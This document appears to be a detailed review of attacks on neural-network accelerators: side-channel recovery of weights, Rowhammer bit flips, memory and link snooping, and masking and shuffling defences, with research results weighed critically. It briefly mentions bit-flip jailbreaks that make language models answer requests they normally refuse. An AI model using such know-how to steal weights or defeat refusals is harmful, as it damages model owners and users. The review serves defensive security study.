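# Attacks on neural-network accelerators: data extraction, model theft and degraded output

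## What an accelerator holds and how it can be attacked

A neural network is a long calculation. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a question, into numbers and combines them with millions or billions of stored numbers, called weights, to produce an answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good. Ordinary processors do this arithmetic slowly, so large models run on accelerators, which are chips designed for it. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and some engineers use field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits can be rearranged after manufacture.

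An accelerator has to hold both the model's weights and the user's data while it works. It usually holds them unencrypted because decrypting the weights at every use would take too long, as Jain, Go and Mahajan explain in *CloakLM* (2026). An attacker with access to the hardware may therefore attempt extraction, which means obtaining the model's design, its weights or the data it processes without permission. Extraction leaves the victim's model working. The attacker may instead attempt degradation, which means deliberately making the model's output worse. This doesn't require copying anything.

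### One inference, from disk to answer

Inference means running a finished model on a new input. Before the first inference, the host (the ordinary computer that controls the accelerator) reads the model's weights from disk into its own memory. It then sends them to the accelerator over PCI Express (PCIe), the standard link between a computer and its add-in cards. According to Jain and colleagues, the weights then stay in the accelerator's memory for as long as the service runs. Every pass through the model reads them, and nothing changes them.

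Operators keep the weights in the accelerator's memory because fetching them again for each answer would take too long. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, which the chip reads at 8 terabytes a second, so reading all of it takes 36 milliseconds. Loading the same amount over the PCIe link, which carries about 128 gigabytes a second in each direction, would take more than two seconds. Because the same data stays in the same place for weeks, an attacker can combine partial captures.

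The user's prompt reaches the host over a network, and software there converts it to numbers. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the host then streams the data into an infeed queue, and the TPU moves it from the queue into its memory. The TPU loads weights into its matrix unit and feeds the data through. The matrix unit is a grid of small circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Each circuit passes its result to a neighbouring circuit, so the grid does not access memory again until the sums are complete. The results go to an outfeed queue, where the host collects them. *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide by Google engineers, adds that the weights pass through a small memory on the chip before they enter the grid.

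The host holds weight files, prompts and finished answers in their most readable form, and all of them cross the PCIe link at some point. The accelerator's memory holds the weights, the activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes from a particular input) and, for a language model, a cache of results from text it has already processed. Several users can share parts of this cache. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes how vLLM, a widely used serving program, can keep a single physical copy of the cached results for a prompt's opening and reuse it for every request that begins the same way. One wrong bit in that copy affects all those requests, even though the weights remain intact.

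Activations can reveal the text that produced them. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) worked backwards from the last-layer activations of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to the input text, and concluded that the activations were as sensitive as the text itself. A result from one small model is weak evidence about today's far larger ones. Still, when a model is too big for one accelerator, its activations travel between chips and between racks, and it would be rash to assume that someone who intercepted them could not recover the prompt.

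An attacker who can read a model's raw bytes from memory does not have to steal its design separately, meaning the number, size and order of its layers. Common software such as PyTorch places weights in large unbroken blocks and reads them in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues argue that an attacker can therefore work out where each layer begins and ends from the raw bytes alone.

Each number exists only for an instant inside the arithmetic units, so an attacker there depends on a side channel, a physical or timing effect of a computation, such as its power use, that reveals something about the data. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2024) gives several reasons why accelerators are poor targets for this. Many multipliers run at once, so a probe picks up a mixture of their signals. The circuits tend to take the same time whatever the data. The secret also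 consists of millions or billions of numbers, whereas a cryptographic key has 128 or 256 bits. Many attackers therefore try to recover only the model's design and not its exact weights.

### What training adds

Training sends batches of examples along the same path and then changes the weights. The accelerator measures how wrong each answer was, then works backwards through the layers to compute gradients, which indicate how each weight should change. This second step is called the backward pass. An optimizer, usually Adam, steadies the changes by keeping two running averages for every weight. A training cluster therefore holds the weights, the training data, the gradients and the optimizer's averages, along with many activations that it must keep until the backward pass has used them.

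This takes a lot of memory. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) gives 16 bytes per weight for training: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for Adam's averages. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 140 gigabytes to run and 1,120 to train, not counting activations. *MegaTrain* (2026) leaves out the master copy and still gives 840 gigabytes for training.

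Engineers save this state to disk at intervals so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. *TierCheck* (2026) puts the size of such a checkpoint, which keeps everything except the gradients, at 14 bytes per weight. A thief would need only two of those bytes to run the model, and could use the other twelve to resume training where the owner left off.

Gradients can also leak training data. When many accelerators train one model, they pool their gradients over a network, and *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) reconstructed private training text from these pooled gradients. The method recovered meaningful text even at a batch size of 128, although pooling should make single examples harder to recover.

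Jain and colleagues nonetheless regard inference as the more exposed phase, because training tends to happen in a few tightly managed clusters, on weights that change constantly, while copies of the finished model run on rented machines in other companies' buildings. This argument is reasonable for weights. It is weaker for training data, which a thief would look for in the training cluster, and for corruption, since a wrong value during training can feed into the next update and so into every later version of the model.

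### Number formats and memory types

The 2-byte working copies are 16-bit floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent, which sets the size, and the rest hold the digits. The two common layouts are FP16, with five exponent bits, and bfloat16, with eight. To save memory, operators often convert a finished model's weights to 8-bit integers, a step called quantization. Each weight becomes a whole number from −128 to 127, and a scale factor shared by many weights converts it back to its original range. NVIDIA's newest chips also support 4-bit numbers.

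A bit flip changes one stored binary digit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the number format determines how much harm it can do. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) distinguishes between high and low bits. The arithmetic for a weight of 0.5 is as follows.

| Format | Weight | After a flip in the highest exponent bit (integer: the top bit) | After a flip in the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |
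| bfloat16 | 0.5 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.5039 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 1/128 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5078 |

An 8-bit weight can only hold values in a small range, which limits the damage from any single bit flip. That limit doesn't apply to a flip in the scale factor, because the scale factor is usually a floating-point number and can become extremely large.

All these bits sit in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each one as a charge in a capacitor. The capacitors are arranged in rows and columns. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR, separate memory chips on the circuit board near the processor. Data-centre accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory inside the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed wiring between memory and processor for an intruder to tap.

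The difference also matters for Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in one row of memory by accessing nearby rows very frequently. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used it against an NVIDIA RTX A6000, which has GDDR6 memory. They knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack on the HBM in server GPUs.

### Confidentiality, integrity and reliability

Confidentiality means that nobody learns the weights, the design, the training data, the prompts or the outputs without permission. Integrity means that nobody changes the weights, the data or the calculation without permission. Lee and colleagues add the third traditional property, availability, which means that users can get an answer.

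For accelerators, reliability is the more useful third term. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses an international definition under which something is reliable if it does its job without failing for a stated period under stated conditions. Reliability can therefore fail without an attacker. For example, a chip with a manufacturing defect may occasionally multiply wrongly without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. A deliberate bit flip breaks integrity and usually reliability as well, and an operator who looks only at the bad output cannot tell whether a defect or an attack caused it.

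The labels vary between authors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies theft of weights as a "privacy compromise". It lists tampering with a model's parameters under availability when the attacker wants to disrupt the service, and under integrity when the attacker wants to steer the model's predictions.

### Stealing a model and spoiling it

Extracting a model is worthwhile because models cost far more to make than to run. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, against an estimated cost of less than half a cent for running a model on a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who has the weights doesn't need to gather data, do the research or train the model, and can use it without the owner's monitoring. The copy doesn't have to be exact. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats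 Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (Joud, Moëllic and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a copy's accuracy, which is how well it does the job, from its fidelity, which is how closely it reproduces the original's predictions, including the mistakes. A competitor wants accuracy, while someone planning a further attack wants fidelity.

An attacker who degrades a model's output benefits from another party's loss, such as a rival service failing or a single decision going the wrong way, rather than from anything they could sell. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) defines a targeted attack as one that makes the model give wrong outputs for specific inputs while keeping its accuracy on the rest.

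Victims will have more trouble noticing a theft than an attack that degrades output. Someone who only records power use or emissions changes nothing in the machine. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) describes such passive attacks as typically stealthy, while interference with voltage, clock or memory often leaves detectable traces. The effects of an untargeted attack soon show in the output, but a targeted one may go unnoticed because the operator's routine accuracy tests still come back normal.

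The biggest difference is that the operator can replace damaged weights but can't recall a stolen copy. RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time had leaked irreversibly, by whatever route. Overwriting damaged weights from a clean file takes only as long as loading them. But reloading doesn't undo what people have already done based on the model's answers, and it repairs only the weights. Lin and colleagues cut models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0% by altering a single branch in NVIDIA's library code while it was in GPU memory. Reloading the weights would not have helped, because they would have run through the same altered code.

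Either attack can help an attacker carry out the other. Most earlier bit-flip attacks on quantized models assume a white-box attacker, one who already knows the model's design and weights. They need this knowledge because at each step the attacker looks for the one bit whose flip would increase the model's error most, and finding it requires gradients at the true weights. A successful extraction provides this knowledge, which is why Joud and colleagues treat extraction as a threat to integrity as well as to intellectual property. However, researchers have begun to design bit-flip attacks that don't require the weights.

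*GPUBreach* shows that corruption can also lead to theft. A GPU keeps its page tables, which record which program may use which part of memory, in the same memory as everything else. Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in their own program's entry, which let them read and write all of the GPU's memory, and they copied a language model's weights from it. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) cites an earlier case, DeepSteal, in which attackers used Rowhammer to recover part of a model's weights.

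Whether a less accurate model is dangerous depends largely on how it is used and whether people can see the failure. NIST defines a system as unsafe when it can lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. The same flipped bit may be a nuisance in a program that sorts photographs but a hazard in a car's vision system. A doctor will ignore a medical model that prints gibberish but may follow one that prints a plausible wrong dose. An attack can also be dangerous without reducing accuracy. Lin and colleagues mention earlier work that used bit flips on GPUs to jailbreak language models, making them answer requests they would normally refuse.

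### Where the attacker stands

What an attacker can do depends mostly on his access to the machine. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, rank physical access as the strongest position. Someone with the device in hand can attach probes, read the memory after a forced restart, or fit an interposer, a device between a memory module and its socket that reads or alters the signals. In a data centre this takes an insider or an intruder, but when the model is inside a camera or a car, the attacker may be the customer who bought it. Lee and colleagues report that some security designs treat memory inside the package, such as HBM, as safe, whereas Jain and colleagues hold that hardware probing could still recover the weights from it.

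A co-tenant is another user whose programs run on the same accelerator or server. Cloud companies have customers share hardware to keep expensive chips busy, and a single Blackwell Ultra can be split into as many as seven partitions. A co-tenant needs no special rights to attack, only an account and a place on the victim's machine. Jain and colleagues also consider attacks from another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network between accelerators.

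The machine's operator, whether a cloud company or one of its administrators, controls the host. Lee and colleagues observe that an attacker with this control can potentially read data on the host before it goes to the accelerator, without sophisticated measurements. The industry's answer is confidential computing, hardware that encrypts and isolates a workload so that the operator cannot read it.

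The earliest attacks come from suppliers, since a designer or factory can add a hardware Trojan, a malicious circuit that leaks data or produces faults. Modern chips combine design blocks from several firms and are often made in an outside factory, so many companies have an opportunity to add one. A Trojan that acts only on a rare trigger can pass the normal tests after manufacture.

An attacker who starts in one of these positions can sometimes reach another. The *GPUBreach* attack began with an ordinary user program and ended with full control of the host, which put the attacker in the operator's position.

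### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have studied these attacks in different ways, and their results are not interchangeable. In a bench measurement, they record or disturb a single device under conditions they control. A success proves that the signal or fault exists in that chip, but not that anyone could repeat the attack in a locked data centre on a model a thousand times larger.

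Experiments on shared machines are closer to real attacks because the attacker and victim use the same accelerator and the attack has to work from end to end. How widely their results apply depends on the machine's settings. Lin and colleagues assumed that the card's error-correcting code, which uses extra stored bits to repair or report a limited number of flipped bits, was switched off. They had found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with the code off by default, so the assumption is realistic for some customers. The result is weak evidence about cards with the code on.

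Simulated attacks are common because they are easy to run. The researcher changes bits in a software copy of a model and measures how much its outputs degrade. This shows how sensitive the model is, but a simulated attacker can flip any bit, while a real one can flip only some. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of memory cells that Rowhammer can flip, and the locations of these cells vary between devices. Two well-known simulated attacks, TBT and ProFlip, needed 84 and 12 freely chosen flips to plant a hidden trigger in a small image classifier. The chance that a given memory module would allow exactly the 12 flips ProFlip used is negligible, and hammering it would also flip unintended bits. A small number of flips in a simulation is therefore better evidence of the model's sensitivity than of a practical attack on hardware.

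Fleet records, the error logs of large data centres, are the only evidence of how often hardware goes wrong across thousands of machines in ordinary use. But they contain only the errors that a check caught, and the entry for a flipped bit looks the same whether a stray particle or a co-tenant flipped it.

Incident reports and expert judgement are the only evidence about what attackers do, and they are the patchiest evidence. When RAND compiled its list of ways to steal weights, it looked for a documented real-world success for each. Where it found none, it could still include a method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several testified to cases that are not public. This is a sensible way to plan a defence, but a method's place on the list does not prove that anyone has used it against an AI company. A lack of reports does not prove much either, at least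 for extraction, because a competent thief leaves the victim's model running as before.

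## Recovering a model from a chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions

A chip represents each binary digit as a high or low voltage, and changing a digit draws a little electric charge from the power supply. Overwriting a number therefore takes slightly more power when more of its digits change. The varying current also produces a magnetic field, which a small coil near the chip can pick up. An attacker can record the power use or the field strength during one inference, and the resulting curve over time is called a trace.

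*Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) divides a chip's power use into an operation-dependent part, a data-dependent part, a constant part and noise. The operation-dependent part reveals the model's design, often by visual inspection alone. The weights affect the data-dependent part, and separating that part from the noise takes statistics and many traces.

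### How layers show in a trace

Simple power analysis means reading operations directly from a trace. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) recorded the emissions of a Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for robots and cameras, while its GPU ran a network with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Both layers were visible in a single raw trace because the software launches a separate GPU program for each. Within a layer, the researchers could distinguish the setup, the multiplications and the final step, which adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. The signal fell almost to nothing in between. Such a trace also indicates a layer's size, since more multiplications take longer on the same hardware.

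Language models leave a similar pattern. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) could count the tokens a model generated, because each token takes one pass through the model and each pass appears as a block in the signal. The first token took longer than the rest. Passes also took longer with larger batches of requests, though not in proportion to batch size.

Power use can also reveal the design of the accelerator itself. Lomet, Salvador and colleagues (2025), in *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters*, built eight versions of an accelerator on an FPGA, combining four degrees of parallelism with 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. They placed a power sensor on the same chip and trained a classifier on 5,120 labelled power traces. The classifier identified the design with more than 95% accuracy from one new trace, and almost without error from the average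 of four, although the attacker neither chose nor saw the inputs. Knowing the design helps an attacker steal the model, because recovering weights requires knowing how the hardware orders its arithmetic. But the classifier only had to choose among the eight versions it had been trained on, all running the same small network for recognising handwritten digits. A co-tenant on a shared FPGA could install such a sensor, and co-tenants can also learn about a model by timing shared hardware.

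### Guessing a weight and testing the guess

To recover weights, attackers use correlation power analysis, a method from attacks on encryption. They run the network many times on known inputs and focus on the moment when the chip multiplies one input by one unknown weight. For each plausible value of that weight, they calculate the product in each run, predict how much power it would have taken, and check how well the predictions match the traces.

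The simplest prediction is the product's Hamming weight, the number of 1 bits it contains. The alternative is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when the product overwrites the previous contents of a register (a small store inside the processor). In practice, the Hamming weight tends to fit values travelling along shared wires, while the Hamming distance tends to fit values written to registers.

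Pearson's correlation coefficient measures the match:

ρ(w) = Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √( Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)² × Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)² )

In this formula, hᵢ is the predicted leakage in run i if the weight were w, tᵢ is the measured power in that run, and h̄ and t̄ are the averages over all runs. The result lies between −1 and 1. The attacker keeps the candidate weight whose result has the largest absolute value, then moves on to the next weight.

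Suppose the inputs in three runs are 1, 5 and 7, and the measured power is 5.0, 9.2 and 6.8 in arbitrary units. Four candidate weights then compare as follows.

| Guessed weight | Products | Number of 1 bits | Correlation with the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 3, 15, 21 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.997 |
| 5 | 5, 25, 35 | 2, 3, 3 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 6, 30, 42 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.997 |

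Weights 3 and 6 tie because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at its end. More traces would not break the tie, since the two predictions are the same for every input. The Hamming distance, which here counts the bits that change in the register, can break it. If the register holds 1 and the chip adds the product to it, an input of 5 takes the total to 16 with weight 3, changing two bits, and to 31 with weight 6, changing four.

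Real weights have similar look-alikes, because doubling a floating-point number changes only its exponent, not its digits. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sign can be ambiguous too. If every input is positive, reversing the signs of all the weights in a kernel changes each predicted number of 1 bits by exactly one. The correlation formula subtracts the average, which removes this difference.

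To recover a whole model, an attacker must also guess the weights in sequence, because each guess depends on the earlier ones. Predicting the running total after the fifth multiplication requires the first four weights. Attacking the second layer requires the first layer's outputs, and therefore its weights. Several of the experiments below avoided this problem by giving the attacker the earlier weights.

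### From microcontrollers to GPUs

Researchers developed these methods in the 1990s to read secret keys from smartcards. The methods first succeeded against neural networks on microcontrollers, the small processors in appliances and sensors, which do one multiplication at a time. Brosch and colleagues recount that in 2019 Batina and colleagues fully reverse-engineered an unknown network from electromagnetic traces, finding the weights by correlation and identifying the functions between the layers by their timing. In 2020, Yoshida and colleagues recovered weights from an FPGA with nine multipliers, and in 2021 Maji and colleagues recovered networks from several microcontrollers.

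A GPU is much harder to attack because it runs many threads (parallel strands of a program) at once, and their timing shifts from one run to the next. According to *BarraCUDA*, earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered only the design of a network. Horvath and colleagues recovered weights by taking a very large number of measurements. They took off the Jetson Nano's heat sink, cooled the chip with a fan and put a probe between two capacitors in its power circuit. Recording up to 20 million traces took ten days, after which each 16-bit weight took about six minutes to compute. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit integer weights, a day of recording was enough. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access.

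The researchers concluded that attacks on moderate-size models were "well within the capabilities of well-resourced adversaries". Recovering ten million weights at six minutes each would take one computer 114 years, though the work can easily be split among many machines. A more serious objection is that they tested only kernels in the first two layers of a network with random weights, rather than a whole trained model.

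### Newer measurements

An attacker can reduce the number of traces needed from the victim by first practising on a device of the same type. In this approach, called a profiled attack, the attacker loads the practice device with chosen weights and learns what the traces look like. Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) did this on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller in *Guess My Weight*. They recorded 50,000 practice traces, grouped them by the number of 1 bits in the product, and used each group's average trace as a template. The noise in one trace was two to three times the difference between neighbouring groups, so the attack still had to combine evidence from many traces.

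The target was a single 32-bit weight, 1.43. Since a 32-bit number has over four billion possible values, they searched in stages. They tested 40,001 evenly spaced values between −2 and 2, refined the best six, and then tested 22,550 exact 32-bit candidates. Five of the best six were doubles of the kind described above, such as 0.715 and −1.43, so the last stage included multiples by powers of two, with both signs. The attack recovered every bit of the weight in 99 of 100 trials with 171 traces, and in every trial with 263 or more.

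This is the most precise recent result, but also one of the narrowest. It concerns the first weight of the first layer in a toy network, on a processor running at 7 megahertz. Fillo and colleagues also practised on the same board they attacked. A thief would have to practise on a different board, and two boards of the same type are never exactly alike.

*Kraken* attacks hardware closer to what runs large models. Horvath and colleagues targeted Tensor Cores, the units in NVIDIA GPUs that multiply matrices, on a Jetson Orin Nano. They photographed the chip's interior using infrared light, which passes through silicon, then found the blocks that contain the registers and placed the probe over or beside one of them. NVIDIA GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, whose threads mostly execute the same instruction at the same time. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the power use of one thread and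 treated that of the others as noise. The new attack predicted the sum over all the results in a warp that involved the same weight, 16 at a time, which turned part of that noise into signal.

With this method they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, each an 8-bit integer. The paper gives the average as 300,000 traces per weight in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, both far fewer than the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed. A single inference uses each weight at several moments, and the researchers identified one weight after about 10,000 traces by combining three of these moments.

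The attack required chosen inputs because each result in a register depended on four weights. The researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that they could attack the remaining weight alone. An attacker who controls the inputs to a camera's chip might be able to do this. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before the first multiplication, so its user cannot set individual numbers to zero. Horvath and colleagues accept that attacks with chosen inputs will not work on language models.

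They nonetheless looked for leakage from a language model at a distance. They ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, on an RTX 4090 desktop card and placed an antenna 100 centimetres away, behind glass. They recorded 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs and averaged the traces for each input. They then tried to recover three weights, one from each of three matrices in the first layer, assuming that the attacker already knew the seven weights before each one. That left 5,106 candidates, among which the true value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. At 25 centimetres without glass, half as many traces gave better results.

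This is good evidence that a graphics card's emissions carry information about a model's weights that can be picked up from across a desk, but very weak evidence that anyone could steal a model that way. The researchers say exploitation is not yet practical. They point out that many companies adapt an open model with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, so a thief would need only those. That reduces the work, but the attacker still cannot choose the numbers that enter the multiplication.

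| Study | Hardware | Position of the sensor | Traces | Recovered | What the attacker already had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horvath and colleagues, *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano GPU | Between capacitors beside the chip | Up to 20 million | 16-bit weights in the first two layers | The network's design and the earlier weights |
| Lomet and colleagues | FPGA | On the same chip | 1 to 4 | Parallelism and number format | Labelled traces from all eight versions |
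| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | On the device's circuit board | 171 to 263 | One 32-bit weight | The design and 50,000 practice traces from the same board |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, near | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | Over or beside the target circuit | 100,000 or 300,000 on average | All 288 first-layer weights, 8-bit | The design and control of the inputs |
| Horvath and colleagues, *Kraken*, far | RTX 4090 GPU | 100 cm away, through glass | 2 million | One of three weights outright | The design and the seven preceding weights |

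### Why a few weights are not a model

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* is the most thorough challenge to the idea that these results will scale, and it shares three authors with *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees the exact Hamming weight or distance of every running total without noise, which is impossible in practice. Such an attacker needs fewer than ten traces to recover a key from AES, the standard encryption method. But 150,000 traces were not enough to recover every weight exactly from a trained image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights.

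Rounding is part of what makes candidate weights hard to tell apart. A 16-bit floating-point number between 8 and 16 can change only in steps of about 0.008, so adding a product of 0.003 to a running total of 8 still gives 8. Two candidates whose products are both rounded away leave identical traces. The problem worsens as the total grows, and near the end of a long sum, neighbouring candidates give the same total for almost every input.

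The other difficulty is that a classifier discards detail, so the intermediate values vary less and less in its deeper layers. Correlation analysis needs these values to vary widely, as they do in encryption, which scrambles its input. Ordinary photographs preserve more variation than the random noise that earlier attackers used as input, but they help only up to a point.

The simulated attack did better at producing a working copy, which can tolerate some errors. With 5,000 noise-free traces, the copy of the eight-layer network was as accurate as the original. VGG-11, an older image classifier with 11 layers, required 20,000 traces. But the attack failed on ResNet-18, which has 21 layers and only slightly more weights than VGG-11, even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 worth of computing. Depth seems to matter far more than the number of weights. A partial copy still has some value,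 because a thief who keeps the recovered early layers needs less data to retrain the rest.

Noise made the attack much less accurate. To estimate a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it roughly reproduced *BarraCUDA*'s success rates of about 86% in the first layer and 76% in the second, for a model with random weights and an attacker who was given the earlier weights. They then substituted a trained model and made the attacker rely on earlier guesses instead. With the same 12.24 million traces, the share of weights recovered exactly fell to 33.9% in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

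Attacks could do better than these figures suggest. The noise estimate is indirect, and it applies to a measuring method that *Kraken* has since improved on. The simulation also left out integer weights. Integer sums don't round in this way, so rounding would not hinder an attack on a model quantized to 8-bit integers, though the loss of variety in deep layers still would.

Parallel arithmetic also makes weights harder to recover. Brosch and colleagues studied a common design in which many multipliers receive the same input at once, each applying a different weight. In a noise-free simulation, the correct weight stopped giving the highest correlation at about 15 multipliers. On a real FPGA, with 100,000 traces of the whole chip's power use, eight multipliers were enough to hide the weights.

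More traces would not solve this, because the interference isn't random. All the multipliers share an input, so their power use rises and falls together, and a wrong weight can match the total better than any of the correct ones. The researchers fitted the correlation of the correct weight to ρ(n) = a·e^(−bn) + c, where n is the number of multipliers and a, b and c depend on the design and on the multiplication under attack. For the eighth multiplication c is 0.393, so the correlation stays high, levelling off near 0.4 as n grows, but wrong candidates correlate more strongly.

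This limit applies only when the multipliers share an input and the measurement covers the whole chip, so the thousands of multipliers in a data-centre accelerator do not by themselves rule out an attack. A probe small enough to pick out a few multipliers avoids the limit. The limit also does not apply when the multipliers work on different inputs, because their power use then behaves like ordinary noise and averages out. The Tensor Cores studied in *Kraken* apply one weight to 16 inputs at a time, which is probably why an antenna a metre away still picked up some information about the weights, even though it could not single out any part of the chip.

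The published claims about recovering a network's design are the best supported, and even critics assume that an attacker can learn its layers. The claim that a probe at the chip can recover individual first-layer weights also holds up. The strongest example on a GPU is *Kraken*, which recovered 288 integer weights. *BarraCUDA*'s conclusion about moderate-size models does not hold up. Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a trained model of realistic depth from such a device. A GPU does leak signals through glass at a metre, but this falls far short of stealing a model. An intruder who can open a machine and remove its heat sink may do better to read the weights directly from memory.

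### Recovering the input

The same measurements can expose the user's data. In this case, the attacker is assumed to know the weights and tries to recover the input. He cannot rely on averaging over many runs, since a user may submit a photograph only once. But a convolutional layer multiplies each pixel by many different weights, so a single trace contains many clues about each pixel.

Mohammadi and colleagues list several attacks that reconstructed images from the power traces of FPGA accelerators. One did not require the model's weights, another worked remotely on a cloud FPGA, and a third trained a generative network to turn traces into images. Even a rough reconstruction can do harm, because a blurred face or medical scan may still identify a patient, whereas a few imprecise weights are of little use.

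There is much less evidence for language models. In the far-field experiment, Horvath and colleagues compared traces from one repeated input with traces from random inputs and found a clear statistical difference after 50,000 recordings. Telling two sets of inputs apart is much easier than reading an unknown prompt from a single trace.

### Masking and shuffling

Masking hides a weight by splitting it into random parts. In 8-bit arithmetic, which wraps round to zero at 256, the chip can represent the weight 3 as 200 and 59, because these add up to 259, which wraps to 3. To multiply the weight by an input of 5, the chip multiplies each part separately and gets 232 and 39 after wrapping. These add up to 271, which wraps to 15, the right product. The chip picks a new random split for each inference. An attacker who doesn't know the split cannot predict the number of 1 bits in either part. A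 practical design keeps the parts separate for as long as possible, since adding them exposes the product.

Even this simplest form doubles the number of multiplications and needs a fresh random number for every weight. Steps such as setting negative numbers to zero depend on the whole value, so designers must find a way to do them on the parts. Brosch and colleagues say masking adds a lot of overhead for these reasons, but designers can usually prove what it protects against. The proof covers attackers who combine up to a certain number of moments in a trace. An attacker who combines more can in principle undo the masking, which cryptographers call a higher-order attack. Brosch and colleagues knew of no such attack on a neural network. *Kraken* has "higher-order" in its title, but it combines moments to need fewer traces from an unprotected chip and does not break masking.

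Shuffling adds less overhead. The chip processes the neurons of a layer, and the multiplications within each neuron, in a new random order every time, so an attacker can't tell which weight is being used at a given moment. The number of traces the attacker needs grows with the square of the number of possible positions, so shuffling 30 neurons would require about 900 times as many. A chip that computes all its neurons at once has no order to shuffle. Brosch and colleagues recommend both defences mainly for small accelerators that do fewer than 15 multiplications at a time, and suggest masking for larger ones when the attacker may use a local probe.

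Horvath and colleagues expect masking and shuffling to hinder attacks on GPUs as well, but they did not test either. They recommend metal shielding against attacks from a distant antenna, where it would make masking and shuffling unnecessary. Shielding is little help against an attacker who can open the case.

Random defences with lower overhead can fail badly. In 2025 Ding and colleagues proposed MACPruning, which randomly skips the less important weights in the first layer so that the traces no longer line up. For *Double Strike* (2026), Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues built their own version on a Cortex-M4, since the original code was not public. Standard correlation analysis recovered only 3 of the 25 important weights they targeted. But the program takes one path for important weights, another for less important weights that it processes and a third for those it skips, and each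 path leaves a distinct shape in the trace. The researchers cut out the pieces with the important weights, lined them up and recovered 24 of the 25 with fewer than 50,000 traces, though they too assumed that the attacker knew the earlier weights. They argue that a program without these branches would also fail, because the chip would still process the important weights in every run.

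## Reading weights from memory and connecting links

An attacker who reads a weight from memory, or from a link on its way to the chip, gets its exact value, whereas power analysis gives only an estimate. An accelerator's chip can hold only a small part of a large model, so it fetches the rest from separate memory on every pass, and a device that records this traffic receives the same bits as the multipliers. The attacker doesn't need to average measurements or choose inputs. The simulated power attack on ResNet-18 failed because of the network's depth, but with this method the last layer is as easy to read as the first.

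The wiring determines how exposed the traffic is. In *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2020) regard the accelerator and its memory chips as hard to open, but the GDDR wiring between them as accessible to anyone who has the device. HBM has no such exposed wiring, but an attacker with the device can still reach the PCIe link to the host, whichever memory the card uses.

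On some devices, an attacker doesn't need a probe to read the weights. Small computers such as NVIDIA's Jetson boards have one memory for both the ordinary processor and the accelerator. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded two image classifiers and a small language model on a Jetson AGX Xavier and recovered every byte of their weights, using standard administrator rights and no software flaw. Insiders and people with stolen credentials may find it simpler to copy the model file from disk.

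### How long a copy takes

Dividing the 140 gigabytes of a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights by a link's speed gives the shortest possible copying time.

| Link | Speed | Time for 140 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of a Blackwell Ultra GPU | 8,000 gigabytes a second | 0.0175 seconds |
| The same GPU's PCIe link, one direction | 128 gigabytes a second | 1.1 seconds |
| PCIe 4.0 link with 16 lanes | 32 gigabytes a second | 4.4 seconds |
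| Network, 10 gigabits a second | 1.25 gigabytes a second | 1 minute 52 seconds |
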